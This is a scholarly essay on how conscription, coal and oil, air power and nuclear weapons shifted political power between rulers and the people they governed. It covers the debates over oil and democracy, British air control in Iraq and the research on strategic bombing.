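Mass military service was neither enough to bring wider voting nor always necessary for it. France gave all men the vote in 1848, when rich men could still buy their way out of the army. Most white American men could vote before the Civil War brought the first national drafts. But the rate of franchise extensions rose from 2.3 to 11.9 per cent a year when conscript armies went to war. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as Aidt and Jensen also found an effect of war in a study designed to test something else. Fighting a war with conscripts probably made an extension of the franchise more likely. The effect seems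 to have been strongest where people without the vote already had parties, unions or allies in parliament that could cite their military service when demanding the vote.

The experience of Black Americans fits this claim. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the Civil War. General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot". In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment banned states from denying the vote because of race. But Black voters in the South soon lost the protection of federal troops, and by the early twentieth century Southern states had taken the vote from most of them through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. About 380,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, and most of those from the South still could not vote when they came home.

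## Coal, factories and oil: workers as a source of power

A government could send its conscripts home when a war ended, but it still needed people to dig coal, run trains and work in factories. Coal let those people live close together. Until about 1800 nearly all energy came from crops, pasture, wood, wind and water, so towns had to stay near the land that fed and warmed them. Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon democracy* (2009) cites estimates that by the 1840s Britain would have needed forests covering twice its own area to replace the energy in its coal. Workers who lived in the same few streets and had the same employer could form unions and parties far more easily than farm labourers.

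Workers had more power if their skills were scarce or if a short stoppage would harm the whole economy. Living close together was not enough, because an employer could replace unskilled strikers within days.

### Why factory owners wanted schools

Many theories of reform in this period, including Acemoglu and Robinson's, assume that the rich made concessions because they feared unrest. In *Das Human-Kapital*, Galor and Moav (2006) argue that industrialists supported mass schooling because it raised their profits.

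Few jobs in early factories required reading. In 1841 fewer than 5 per cent of male workers in England had jobs that strictly required it, and owners grew richer mainly by adding machines. But each extra machine adds less if the workers running it lack skills, so owners eventually gained more from more skilled workers than from more machines. Each extra year of teaching the same person also brings a smaller return, so it made sense to teach many children for a few years each. Poor parents could not borrow against a child's future wages to pay for school.

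A single employer would not pay for schooling either, because a trained worker could leave for a rival. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s that manufacturers who set up schools would do so "in order that others may reap the benefit". Suppose a school costs £100 a year and adds £4 to the yearly profits of each of 50 factories. No owner would fund it alone, but a yearly tax of £2 on each factory would cover the cost and leave every owner £2 better off. In Galor and Moav's model, educated workers then earn enough to save and invest, until the division between capitalists and workers fades.

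The dates give the theory some support. The share of English children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11 per cent in 1855 to 25 per cent in 1870 and 74 per cent in 1900. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, British goods led in only 10 of 90 categories, and one juror blamed the country's lack of industrial education. Parliament made the government responsible for elementary schooling in 1870, fourteen years before working-class voters became the majority in most industrial counties.

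Galor and Moav tested the theory on the Education Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. They compared the votes of 455 members of Parliament with the share of jobs in skilled industries in each member's county. Members from counties where that share was higher were more likely to support the act, even after allowing for income and for the number of Protestants outside the Church of England, who disliked the role the act gave the Church.

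Party mattered far more. Conservatives voted for the act by 155 to 3 and Liberals against it by 98 to 19, with many abstentions on both sides. When Galor and Moav controlled for party, the effect of skilled industry shrank by more than a third and was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. They found that skilled industry also made a county more likely to elect Conservatives, so party may have been one way industry influenced the vote. But skilled workers wanted schools too, and we cannot separate their wishes from their employers' using county votes.

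Politicians also had other reasons to build schools. Prussia made schooling compulsory in the eighteenth century, well before it industrialised, mainly to unify the state. After the Reform Act of 1867 nearly doubled the British electorate, the politician Robert Lowe said that Parliament must persuade "our future masters to learn their letters". Industry probably sped up the growth of schooling and changed what schools taught, but it did not start that growth. In the model of concession and repression, the ruler loses nothing by granting a measure that pays for itself, so workers can gain it without threatening anyone, but they can rely on it only as long as their employers need their skills.

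### How coal gave miners leverage

Mitchell explains why coal miners' threats worked. Most coal came from a few districts, such as South Wales and the Ruhr in Germany, and travelled along a few railways and canals to ports, factories and power stations. Large numbers of workers had to gather where these routes met. Mitchell argues that their power came from their ability to cut off energy, as well as from their unions and ideas.

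Miners were also difficult to supervise. In the traditional method, two men worked their own chamber and decided for themselves where to cut and how much coal to leave to support the roof. Miners often struck to protect this independence against machines or longer hours. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries.

In 1873 Friedrich Engels dismissed the general strike, arguing that workers organised well enough to hold one could already overthrow the state. A wave of German coal strikes in 1889 helped persuade the new emperor, Wilhelm II, to abandon Bismarck's hard line and support labour reforms. By 1918 William Lyon Mackenzie King, a labour adviser to the Rockefeller family and later prime minister of Canada, was warning that a sudden halt in mines and railways would paralyse a country more effectively than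 a wartime blockade. Mitchell concludes that this danger helped push industrialists and their allies to accept welfare programmes and universal suffrage.

Workers' power depended on several groups acting together. British miners, railwaymen and transport workers formed an alliance before the First World War, but in 1921 the other two groups refused to strike in support of the miners. In 1926 the unions called a general strike but ended it after nine days. The miners stayed on strike for months while Britain imported coal, then returned to work for longer hours and lower pay.

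### Why oil needs fewer workers

Oil changed each stage of this system. Natural pressure pushes much of the oil to the surface, so a field needs few workers for the energy it yields. Those workers are above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines do the work that railwaymen did for coal. An official in Lebanon complained that one cotton mill in Tripoli employed four times as many people as the city's oil terminal and refinery combined.

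Oil is also light and fluid enough to ship cheaply across oceans. About 15 per cent of the world's coal crossed borders in the twentieth century, compared with 60 to 80 per cent of its oil from the 1920s onwards. Shipowners could register tankers in countries with weak labour laws, and a tanker could change its destination at sea. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree with a single trunk and the oil network to an electrical grid. If one railway carries all of a city's coal, a strike on that railway cuts off the supply. If four oil ports each supply a quarter of a country's needs and can handle a third more than usual, and one closes, the other three can make up the shortfall.

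Mitchell adds that politicians promoted oil partly for this reason. After the Second World War, American planners sent scarce steel to the Middle East for pipelines and used Marshall Plan aid to help Europe buy oil, and they justified this partly as a way to weaken Europe's coal miners. But falling prices also gave Europe a good reason to change fuels. By Mitchell's own figures, a barrel of oil in 1970 cost a third of its 1920 price after inflation.

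### The Royal Navy gives up coal

The Royal Navy had switched to oil much earlier, mainly to improve its ships. It already had dozens of oil-burning destroyers in 1912, when Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, approved a class of fast battleships that would burn only oil. A ton of oil holds more energy than a ton of coal, so ships could go faster and farther. Sailors could refuel with a hose instead of spending a day shovelling coal. The American writer Lewis Mumford later said that liquid fuel had freed "a race of galley slaves, the stokers". Oil also took away the kind of power that stokers on German battleships used in 1918, when they put out the ships' fires.

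Churchill had reasons to distrust coal as well. The navy's best coal came from South Wales, where he had sent troops during a miners' strike in 1910. In 1912 about a million miners struck across Britain. These strikes may have influenced his decision to switch the navy to oil, though oil's advantages at sea were reason enough. Much of the fleet still burned coal when war broke out. In July 1915 some 200,000 South Wales miners struck in defiance of a new wartime law, and the government granted most of their demands within a week.

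Britain had plenty of coal but hardly any oil. In 1914 the government bought a controlling share of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company for about £2.2 million, and that autumn it sent troops to the head of the Persian Gulf, partly to protect the company's refinery. In 1917 German submarines sank so many tankers that the navy had to limit its ships' speed to save fuel. Oil made the navy less dependent on Welsh miners but more dependent on Persia, the United States and safe sea routes.

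### The British miners' strikes of 1974 and 1984–85

In November 1973, weeks after Arab states had cut oil supplies, British miners stopped working overtime. The Conservative prime minister, Edward Heath, limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. When the miners began a full strike in February, Heath called an election over who governed Britain. He lost his majority, and the new Labour government gave the miners a large pay rise. Ten years later the miners fought another Conservative government, led by Margaret Thatcher, and went back to work without an agreement.

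| | 1974 | 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Miners employed | About 250,000 | About 180,000 |
| Main demand | Higher pay | No pit closures on economic grounds |
| Start of strike | February, after three months without overtime | March, as demand for heating fell |
| Oil supply | World price had almost quadrupled since October | Britain produced more than it used |
| Support among miners | 81 per cent in a ballot | No national ballot, and most Nottinghamshire miners kept working |
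| Length of strike | Four weeks | One year |

Oil helped Thatcher withstand the miners' strike even though coal still provided about three-quarters of the fuel for power stations, at least as large a share as in 1974. Britain also had oil-fired stations that normally ran very little, and in 1984 they burned several times as much oil as the year before. This supports Mitchell's view that strikes lose force when energy can reach users by another route.

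The government had also prepared for a strike. In 1978 *The Economist* published a leaked plan in which the Conservative politician Nicholas Ridley proposed large coal stocks, imports, non-union lorry drivers and mobile squads of police. Thatcher gave way to the miners over pit closures in 1981, when coal stocks were too low for a long strike, and then built up the stocks. By March 1984 pits and power stations held about 50 million tonnes. Power stations burned about 80 million tonnes a year, so this was enough for more than seven months, though pickets could block some of it.

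Policing had also changed since 1972, when thousands of pickets forced the police to close a fuel depot in Birmingham. In 1984 a national centre moved officers between counties, and the police turned back pickets on the roads and made more than 11,000 arrests. This helped keep the Nottinghamshire mines open. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 restricted picketing and let employers sue unions, though the state-owned coal board made little use of them. Working miners did the union more damage by suing it for striking without a ballot. A court fined the union and ordered its funds seized.

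Because all these things differed between the two strikes, comparing the strikes cannot show how much each one mattered. Coal stocks and oil gave the government time, but it might not have been enough. In September 1984 the supervisors responsible for safety underground voted by more than four to one to strike. No mine could legally operate without them, so they could have closed the Nottinghamshire pits as well, but their union accepted a settlement in October. Even if the government had had the same fuel supplies, the miners might have done better if they had been united.

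### Strikes in the oilfields

Oil workers also had leverage, as Mitchell's own examples show. In Iraq in 1948, they shut down K3, a pumping station that stood where the main pipeline divided and supplied fuel to the other stations. The company surrounded the strikers with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. After two weeks the strikers set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, and the police trapped them on the way. In Saudi Arabia, oil workers held a general strike in 1956 to demand a constitution and the right to form unions and parties. Aramco, the American oil company, identified the strike's leaders to the security forces, and the government jailed or deported them.

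Iranian oil workers had far more effect in 1978. About 37,000 of them joined the protests against the shah, and in a few weeks oil output fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. The strike took away most of the government's income, and the shah fled in January 1979. An oil strike may ruin the government at home even if it does little harm to distant consumers, who can buy from elsewhere. Venezuelan oil workers and managers also stopped most production for about two months from December 2002, but President Hugo Chávez survived by dismissing some 18,000 of them.

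The timing of reform also causes problems for Mitchell's theory. France gave all men the vote in 1848, before coal strikes had much force, and western Europe's welfare states kept growing in the 1950s and 1960s as oil replaced coal. The Soviet Union depended heavily on coal but suppressed strikes for decades. Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, praises the history in the book Mitchell based on his article, but finds its politics limited. Mitchell proposes that ordinary citizens take part in debates about energy and expertise, which Labban regards as carbon democracy in another form.

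Mitchell explains well why miners could strike effectively and why oil workers in one country had less power over consumers in another. He is less convincing when he links fuels to whole systems of government, because workers also needed allies and the freedom to organise.

### States that live on oil revenue

Oil can also make a ruler less dependent on taxpayers. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. Rent here means income above the cost of production, so a barrel of oil that costs $10 to produce and sells for $70 yields $60 in rent. A government that collects $50 of that on each of 2 million barrels a day receives $36.5 billion a year. In a country of 5 million people, that is $7,300 per person, without any tax on wages.

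*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes three ways in which oil income might protect an authoritarian government. The ruler can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and benefits, so people have less reason to demand a say. The ruler can also pay for larger security forces. Finally, a country can grow rich on oil without the changes in education and work that often help people to organise. Brazilian gold similarly helped Portugal's king rule without parliament.

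Some specialists doubt the argument about taxes. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand accountable government, although heavy taxes had caused revolts. Mitchell objects that theorists of the rentier state consider oil only after it has become government revenue, and so overlook workers and foreign companies. In Iran, for example, the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, nationalised the oil industry in 1951, and two years later the CIA helped overthrow him. A country may therefore lack democracy partly because foreign powers wanted its oil.

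### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross tested the claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its oil exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. He allowed for income, past democracy, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of it. Food exports had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs more people than oil and brings the state little rent.

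Ross estimated that oil did more damage to democracy in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 began to export $10 billion of oil a year, his model predicts that its democracy score would fall by 0.93 in five years. If the average income were $8,000, the score would fall by only 0.16. But when Ross used a method that compares each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Oil states might therefore be less democratic because of some older, lasting difference between them and other countries.

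Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, pursued this objection with data going back to 1800. They followed 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. Only eight did, while 19 became more democratic as it rose and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also ran statistical tests on up to 163 countries, allowing for lasting differences between them, and found no sign that resources harmed democracy.

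Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. They noted that only four countries produced significant amounts of oil in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974. A theory about rulers who live on oil revenue therefore has little bearing on the earlier period, when few rulers received much of it.

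Andersen and Ross also criticised Haber and Menaldo for studying most resource-rich countries without a comparison group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states changed much more. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers. When they allowed the effect of oil on democracy to change in the early 1980s, it became negative even with Haber and Menaldo's controls.

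The size of the effect is uncertain. In one version of Andersen and Ross's model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If they date the change in oil's effect to 1984 instead of 1980, the score falls by 4.7 points. They admit that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change. The end of the Cold War and the fall of Latin American dictatorships account for much of the democratic progress elsewhere, and few of the countries involved were large oil producers.

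Both sides also face the problem that governments influence how much oil companies find and pump. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, addresses this by using the location of sedimentary basins, the rock formations where oil can form, which predict oil production but which no government can change. Countries whose geology led them to produce more oil between 1966 and 2008 were less democratic in 2008, mainly if their rulers had already faced few constraints between 1950 and 1965. But these basins are more common in countries that had large Muslim populations in 1950, and the estimated effect on democracy shrinks, though it remains negative, after accounting for this.

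Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think that any harm oil does to democracy is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil helped some of the smallest of these become separate states. Larger neighbours absorbed similar territories that had no oil, so worldwide comparisons include the small monarchies but not those territories. Mexico and Indonesia became democratic around the end of the twentieth century while producing a lot of oil, and Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may even have helped some new democracies to last.

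*Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, by Schmoll and Swenson, finds no consensus on whether oil harms democracy in general, though it finds substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Oil revenue has probably helped some dictatorships survive since the 1970s, but the case that it turns democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Guyana, which is poorer and has weaker institutions, began pumping oil in 2019, and *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, concludes that oil has not fundamentally transformed its politics.

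## Air power: ruling and bombing from above

Oil income made some rulers less dependent on taxpayers, and in the 1920s aircraft seemed to make others less dependent on garrisons. A pilot could reach a village in an hour when soldiers needed days, and faced little risk from people who had only rifles. Some strategists also expected bombers to win wars between great powers by turning civilians against their own governments. Both the rulers and the strategists hoped to control people without occupying their land.

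### Wells and Douhet

H. G. Wells (1908) wrote the novel *The War in the Air* in 1907, when few people had seen an aeroplane. In the novel, a German airship fleet bombards New York until the city's leaders surrender. The Germans have too few men to occupy the city, so when its people go on fighting, the airships can only destroy more of it. The war spreads, governments collapse and nobody wins.

The Italian general Giulio Douhet was far more confident. In *The Command of the Air*, first published in 1921, he reasoned that defenders could not guard the whole sky. A country should therefore spend its money on bombers, destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground, and then attack cities with explosives, fire and poison gas. He expected terrified civilians to force their government to make peace, perhaps before its army had finished mobilising.

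In Douhet's theory, the attacker does not have to control the people it bombs, but those people need enough power over their own government to make it surrender. Douhet paid less attention to what a government might do to citizens who demanded peace.

### Holding Iraq from the air

Britain took Iraq from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War. In 1919 it had 25,000 British and 80,000 Indian troops there, and by early 1920 the occupation cost about £18 million a year (Omissi 1990, *British Air Power and Colonial Control in Iraq*). Winston Churchill, the minister for both the army and the air force, asked the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), Hugh Trenchard, to take charge of Iraq. Churchill thought that with the help of aircraft armed with gas bombs, as few as 4,000 British and 10,000 Indian soldiers could police the country. Trenchard wanted a peacetime role that would keep his new service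 independent of the army and navy, and his staff drew up a plan for ten squadrons.

A revolt began that summer, before the plan could take effect. According to Omissi, some 131,000 tribesmen took part at its height, and perhaps half of them had modern rifles. Britain sent about 29,000 reinforcements, most of them Indian. Corum's *Air Control* puts the cost at £40 million and the dead at about 1,000 soldiers and an estimated 8,450 rebels. Britain then installed an Arab king, Faisal, and in October 1922 gave the RAF command of all British forces in Iraq. The RAF had eight squadrons and four companies of armoured cars there.

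This was air control, the policing of territory with aircraft in place of garrisons. British military spending in Iraq fell from more than £20 million a year to less than £3.5 million in 1925, according to MERIP's 1992 book review, *David Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control*. Aircraft do not account for all of this fall. The revolt had ended, and Corum points out that India's budget paid for the Indian brigades that stayed in Iraq, while Iraqi revenue supported a new local army.

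The saving mattered politically because several popular British newspapers wanted Britain to leave Iraq. Taxpayers who objected to a garrison of 100,000 men had less reason to object to eight squadrons. In the earlier model's terms, repression had become cheap enough for Britain to stay. Rifles, one of Orwell's simple weapons, had helped Iraqis win an Arab government but were of little use against aircraft.

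### Bombing and taxes

Air control replaced the punitive expedition, in which soldiers marched to a rebellious district and burned its houses and crops. An operation usually began with reports from RAF intelligence officers called Special Service Officers, who toured the districts and talked to the sheikhs who led the tribes. If a tribe disobeyed, officials summoned its leaders and set terms. If the leaders refused, aircraft were supposed to drop warning leaflets and then bomb the villages until the disruption to daily life made people submit.

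In 1921 Churchill told officials in Iraq not to use aircraft to collect revenue. Sluglett (1976), in *The Royal Air Force in Iraq*, shows that this had little effect in Samawa, a poor southern district where in 1923 the authorities tried to collect taxes for the first time in many years. John Glubb, a Special Service Officer, reported that a powerful sheikh had diverted the local water supply, and suggested listening to people's grievances. Instead the government summoned several sheikhs at 48 hours' notice and demanded money as a guarantee of their tribes' good behaviour. Two of the three who came said they had long since lost control of their tribes. The interior ministry had advised its inspector that any bombing "must be for defiance of Government orders and not to increase the exchequer". The RAF bombed the area over two weeks and killed 144 people.

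The fear lasted. In 1925 small police columns with air support counted sheep for the animal tax in the same area and met no opposition. Five years later an officer reported that whole sections of the tribes might help their relatives resist the police if they did not fear bombing. Corum, however, thinks such effects were usually temporary, and that a tribe often returned to raiding within a year or so.

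Bombing also hit people who had done nothing. On India's north-west frontier in November 1928, 102 of 182 bombs missed the villages they were aimed at. Crews sometimes attacked friendly villages by mistake, and officers often gave no warning because they thought surprise worked better. The RAF also helped the British government against strikers at home and rebels in Ireland, but ministers never tried to rule Britain or Ireland by bombing villages.

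Ground forces remained necessary. At least a brigade of Indian troops stayed in Iraq until the 1930s, and by 1926 the Iraqi army had six infantry battalions and four cavalry regiments. The Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud held out for three years from 1923, although the RAF bombed his capital for months. His men hid their camps and moved at night. Aircraft worked best when soldiers had already found the rebels and pinned them down. In the Arab revolt in Palestine from 1936 to 1939, the army refused to let the RAF bomb villages. Corum thinks the army was right, because the country was more urban and news of a mistaken attack would have spread quickly.

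Aircraft helped Britain keep its influence over Iraq, and they helped Faisal's government in Baghdad dominate people who had kept most Ottoman tax collectors away. In 1925 Leo Amery, who had expected aircraft to make geography matter less and was now the minister responsible for Iraq, said that if British aeroplanes left, "the whole structure would inevitably fall to pieces". Iraq is a clear case of coercive imbalance, since its rulers could call on weapons far more modern than its economy. Sluglett argues that air control became a substitute for administration, because bombing was quicker than investigating a complaint about water. Air control did not make the government secure in its own capital. In 1936, four years after independence, Iraqi officers sent aircraft to drop leaflets and a few bombs on Baghdad, and the prime minister resigned.

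### Did bombing break Germany and Japan?

Eight squadrons could police Iraq because the villagers had no aircraft. Bombing a great power took far more people. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) states that Allied combat strength peaked at about 28,000 aircraft and 1.3 million men in combat commands, and that nearly 159,000 American and British airmen were lost. Millions of factory workers supported them. At this scale bombers did not save labour, and governments that used them still depended on mass service and broad taxes.

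The US government set up the Survey in 1944 to measure the effects of bombing. It estimated that Allied bombs killed about 300,000 German civilians and made 7.5 million homeless. Germans lost confidence in victory and in their leaders, but kept working efficiently as long as they had the means. The Survey attributed much of this to the power of a police state. A German who wanted peace could not vote for it, and could be executed for saying so. People who had lost their homes also relied more on the authorities for food and shelter.

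Attacks on fuel did more harm to the German war effort. Germany made much of its oil from coal, in a few large plants. These plants were producing 316,000 tons a month when the Allies began to attack them heavily in the spring of 1944. By September output had fallen to 17,000 tons, which left German aircraft and tanks short of fuel. The Survey concluded that air power had been decisive in western Europe, though not in the way Douhet predicted.

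In Japan the United States Strategic Bombing Survey asked people when they had begun to expect defeat. Only about 2 per cent had thought it probable in June 1944, but 68 per cent did just before the surrender, and more than half of those gave air raids as the main reason. Even so, habits of obedience and the police kept the population under control until the end. The emperor and a few ministers decided to surrender, and by then they also faced a naval blockade, a Soviet attack and atomic bombs. The interviews took place after the war, so the defeat may have affected what people remembered, but we know without relying on them that neither country had a popular uprising for peace.

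### Punishment and denial

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape compared air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians so that their government will give in, from denial, which prevents the enemy's military plan from working. In *Hammer and Anvil*, a later account of the same research, Pape counts 40 cases and concludes that punishment "is rarely, if ever, effective". Denial works more often, usually when aircraft and ground forces act together. If enemy troops gather to resist an army, aircraft can destroy them, and if they scatter to avoid the aircraft, the army can defeat them group by group.

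Pape's best comparison comes from the Vietnam War, in which the United States supported South Vietnam against the communist North and the Viet Cong, communist insurgents in the South. From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed the North heavily but did not stop it from supporting the Viet Cong. A similar campaign in 1972 killed fewer civilians but helped bring the North to an agreement. By then the North had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion with tanks and supply lines, which aircraft could attack. Pape calls the 1972 campaign a modest success, and the North conquered the South three years later.

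Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo in 1999, after eleven weeks of NATO bombing, is the hardest case for Pape's theory. NATO had not invaded, and its bombs had killed about 500 Serb civilians and damaged the economy. Pape thinks Serbia's president gave in mainly because he feared an invasion, but he accepts that the harm to civilians and the economy may have played a part.

Some scholars have found his categories too mechanistic, as the military affairs website War on the Rocks notes. One raid on a railway can both starve a city and delay an army. Studying only campaigns that took place may also make punishment look weaker than it is, because a government that gives in to a threat is never bombed. The evidence against Douhet is still strong. He predicted that bombing civilians would win wars quickly, but it is hard to find one case among 40 where it clearly did.

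### A rounding rule in Vietnam

Comparing bombed villages with others is usually misleading, because air forces bomb places where rebels are already strong. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) avoids this problem in South Vietnam, where American aircraft and guns also attacked areas near villages.

From 1969, American advisers answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy in each hamlet. A computer turned most of the answers into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number, and combined them into one grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Planners used the grade to help choose targets. Two very similar hamlets could get different grades because a score of 4.49 was rounded to 4 and a score of 4.51 to 5. The computer never printed the unrounded scores, so planners could not tell how close a hamlet was to the next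 grade.

Dell and Querubin reconstructed those scores from old computer tapes and compared hamlets just above and just below the thresholds, which had been alike beforehand. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold, against an average of 28 per cent. There was no such gap in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners, so the grades themselves probably caused the extra strikes.

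The table shows their estimates of what would happen if a hamlet went from no strikes to the average level over the rest of the American war.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
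| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

The guerrilla squads were made up of local people, so the first result suggests that bombing led more villagers to join the insurgency, and did not just attract fighters from elsewhere. Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further strikes more likely.

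The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Over the whole period, falling just below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes by only 4.4 points. The rise described in the table is 26 points, about six times as large. The estimates are also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 5 to 49 points for guerrilla squads. The results apply only to strikes that planners ordered with little information, because planners would have bombed a known headquarters whatever the hamlet's grade.

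Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a military boundary. The US Army, to the south, relied on heavy firepower, while the Marines, to the north, placed small units in villages and built schools and clinics. Hamlets just inside the Marines' area had better schooling and health care and suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, but the Viet Cong's political branch was about as active there as on the Army's side. In a wider comparison, people in the Marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. The two services differed in other ways, such as how long officers stayed in combat posts, so the comparison is less reliable than the one based on rounding.

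Indiscriminate force does not always backfire. Dell and Querubin cite Jason Lyall's study of Chechnya, which found that insurgent attacks fell in villages that Russian artillery had shelled.

### Punishing people and governing them

Bombing seems to have helped the Iraqi government collect taxes, but in South Vietnam it made tax collection less likely. The difference may be partly due to the evidence from Iraq, which comes mostly from British officers, some of whom wanted to show that air control worked. Nobody compared bombed districts there with similar ones that were not bombed.

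But the two governments also wanted different things. Baghdad wanted people to hand over sheep and money and stop resisting the police, and fear can sometimes achieve that. The United States wanted a South Vietnamese state that people would support after American troops left. Such a state needed villagers to serve on committees, join local organisations and report insurgents, all of which they could quietly refuse to do.

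A threat also works only if people can do what it demands. American leaflets told Vietnamese villagers to keep the Viet Cong out or expect "death from the sky", but unarmed farmers could not expel armed men. The sheikhs at Samawa who had lost control of their tribes were in much the same position. But the Viet Cong recruited, taxed and ran their own political organisation, so an angry villager had another side to join, whereas people in Samawa had no rival government to turn to.

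Aircraft can make disobedience more dangerous, but they cannot find out who owes tax, settle a quarrel over water or staff a school. The RAF needed Glubb and his colleagues to tell it whom to bomb, but ignored much of what they said about why people were disobeying. Armed drones have since made it easier to watch people from the air, though not to do the rest of this work. Rulers who rely on air power therefore need fewer soldiers, but they still need people on the ground who know the district and officials its inhabitants will obey.

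### An air force above the states

Some reformers between the wars wanted to use bombers to police governments. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) shows that British and American campaigners seriously proposed a world organisation with its own air force. Its British advocates included the Labour politician Philip Noel-Baker and the Liberal politician David Davies. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) traces their support to an old liberal belief that international law could prevent war and a new fear that nothing could stop a bomber. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, voiced that fear in 1932, telling Parliament that "The bomber will always get through."

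The plan used this weakness to give authority to the League of Nations, the international body founded after the First World War. If no country could defend itself against bombers, none could defy the League once it had enough of them. National governments would give up their own bombers. Many plans also put airlines under international control, because a country might otherwise turn its airliners into bombers.

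France proposed a scheme of this kind at the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva in 1932. Other governments suspected that it would preserve French military superiority, and few wanted to hand their best weapons to someone else. Britain also had an interest in air control, and its draft treaty of 1933 would have banned bombing except for police work in remote regions. Lord Londonderry, the air minister, later told Parliament how hard it had been to keep the bomber for use in the Middle East and India. Scovill's *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934* finds that much of the government agreed with him. Germany left the conference in October 1933 and soon built its own air force.

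Even with more goodwill, the League would have had trouble running such a force. It had no taxpayers, recruits or aircraft factories, so it would have had to borrow them from the countries it might need to punish. British airmen would have had to bomb London if the League ordered it. A small force could have coerced only weak states, and the Second World War showed how large a force it took to defeat a strong state. The scheme also relied on Douhet's assumption that a government would give in when its cities were bombed.

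The idea came closest to success near the end of that war, when the Allies controlled the skies. In 1944 their planners included an air force in their design for the United Nations, as Zaidi describes, and the UN Charter still asks members to keep air force units ready for joint action. These units would have remained national, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have vetoed their use. By 1947 the great powers had failed to agree on how much each country should contribute or where to base the units, and the UN never formed the force. Many of its supporters had already shifted to calling for international control of atomic energy, which had produced a more powerful weapon.

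## Nuclear weapons and the concentration of decision

On 6 August 1945 one American bomber with a crew of twelve destroyed Hiroshima. The Allied bombing of Germany had needed 1.3 million men in combat commands. The atomic bomb took very few people to use, although building it still took many, about 130,000 at the peak of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme.

### Orwell's and Brodie's forecasts

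Two months later, Orwell applied his rule about expensive weapons to the bomb. If it had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he wrote, it might have caused a return to barbarism, or brought down the centralised police state. But only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort of making one. He therefore expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world, tacitly agree not to bomb one another, and threaten only people who could not retaliate. No enemy could conquer these states, and their own people would lose all power to revolt. He called the result a permanent "cold war".

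Orwell forecast relations between the great powers well. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. He was wrong about weaker peoples. Algeria won independence from France two years after France tested its first bomb, and Vietnamese and Afghan fighters outlasted the two superpowers. Poorer states such as Pakistan and North Korea also built the bomb. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) adds that Orwell did not consider what would happen if a super-state collapsed.

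The American strategist Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, started from the lack of any good defence. Even the winner of an atomic war would lose its cities, so the purpose of armed forces had to change from winning wars to preventing them. They could do this by ensuring that an attacker would suffer the same kind of attack in return. Even a small chance of retaliation could deter an attack. Suppose a conquest is worth 10 to an aggressor and retaliation would make it lose 2,000. A 1 per cent chance of retaliation is an expected loss of 20, which is enough to deter a ruler who weighs the odds. Brodie also thought that having more bombs than the enemy would make little difference.

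He saw that such a war would leave the public with almost nothing to do. Factories and recruits would be useless once the cities were destroyed, so a country would have to fight with the weapons and troops it already had. He wanted the retaliatory force to live apart from the rest of the nation, under a commander free to strike back without orders, since the government might be dead.

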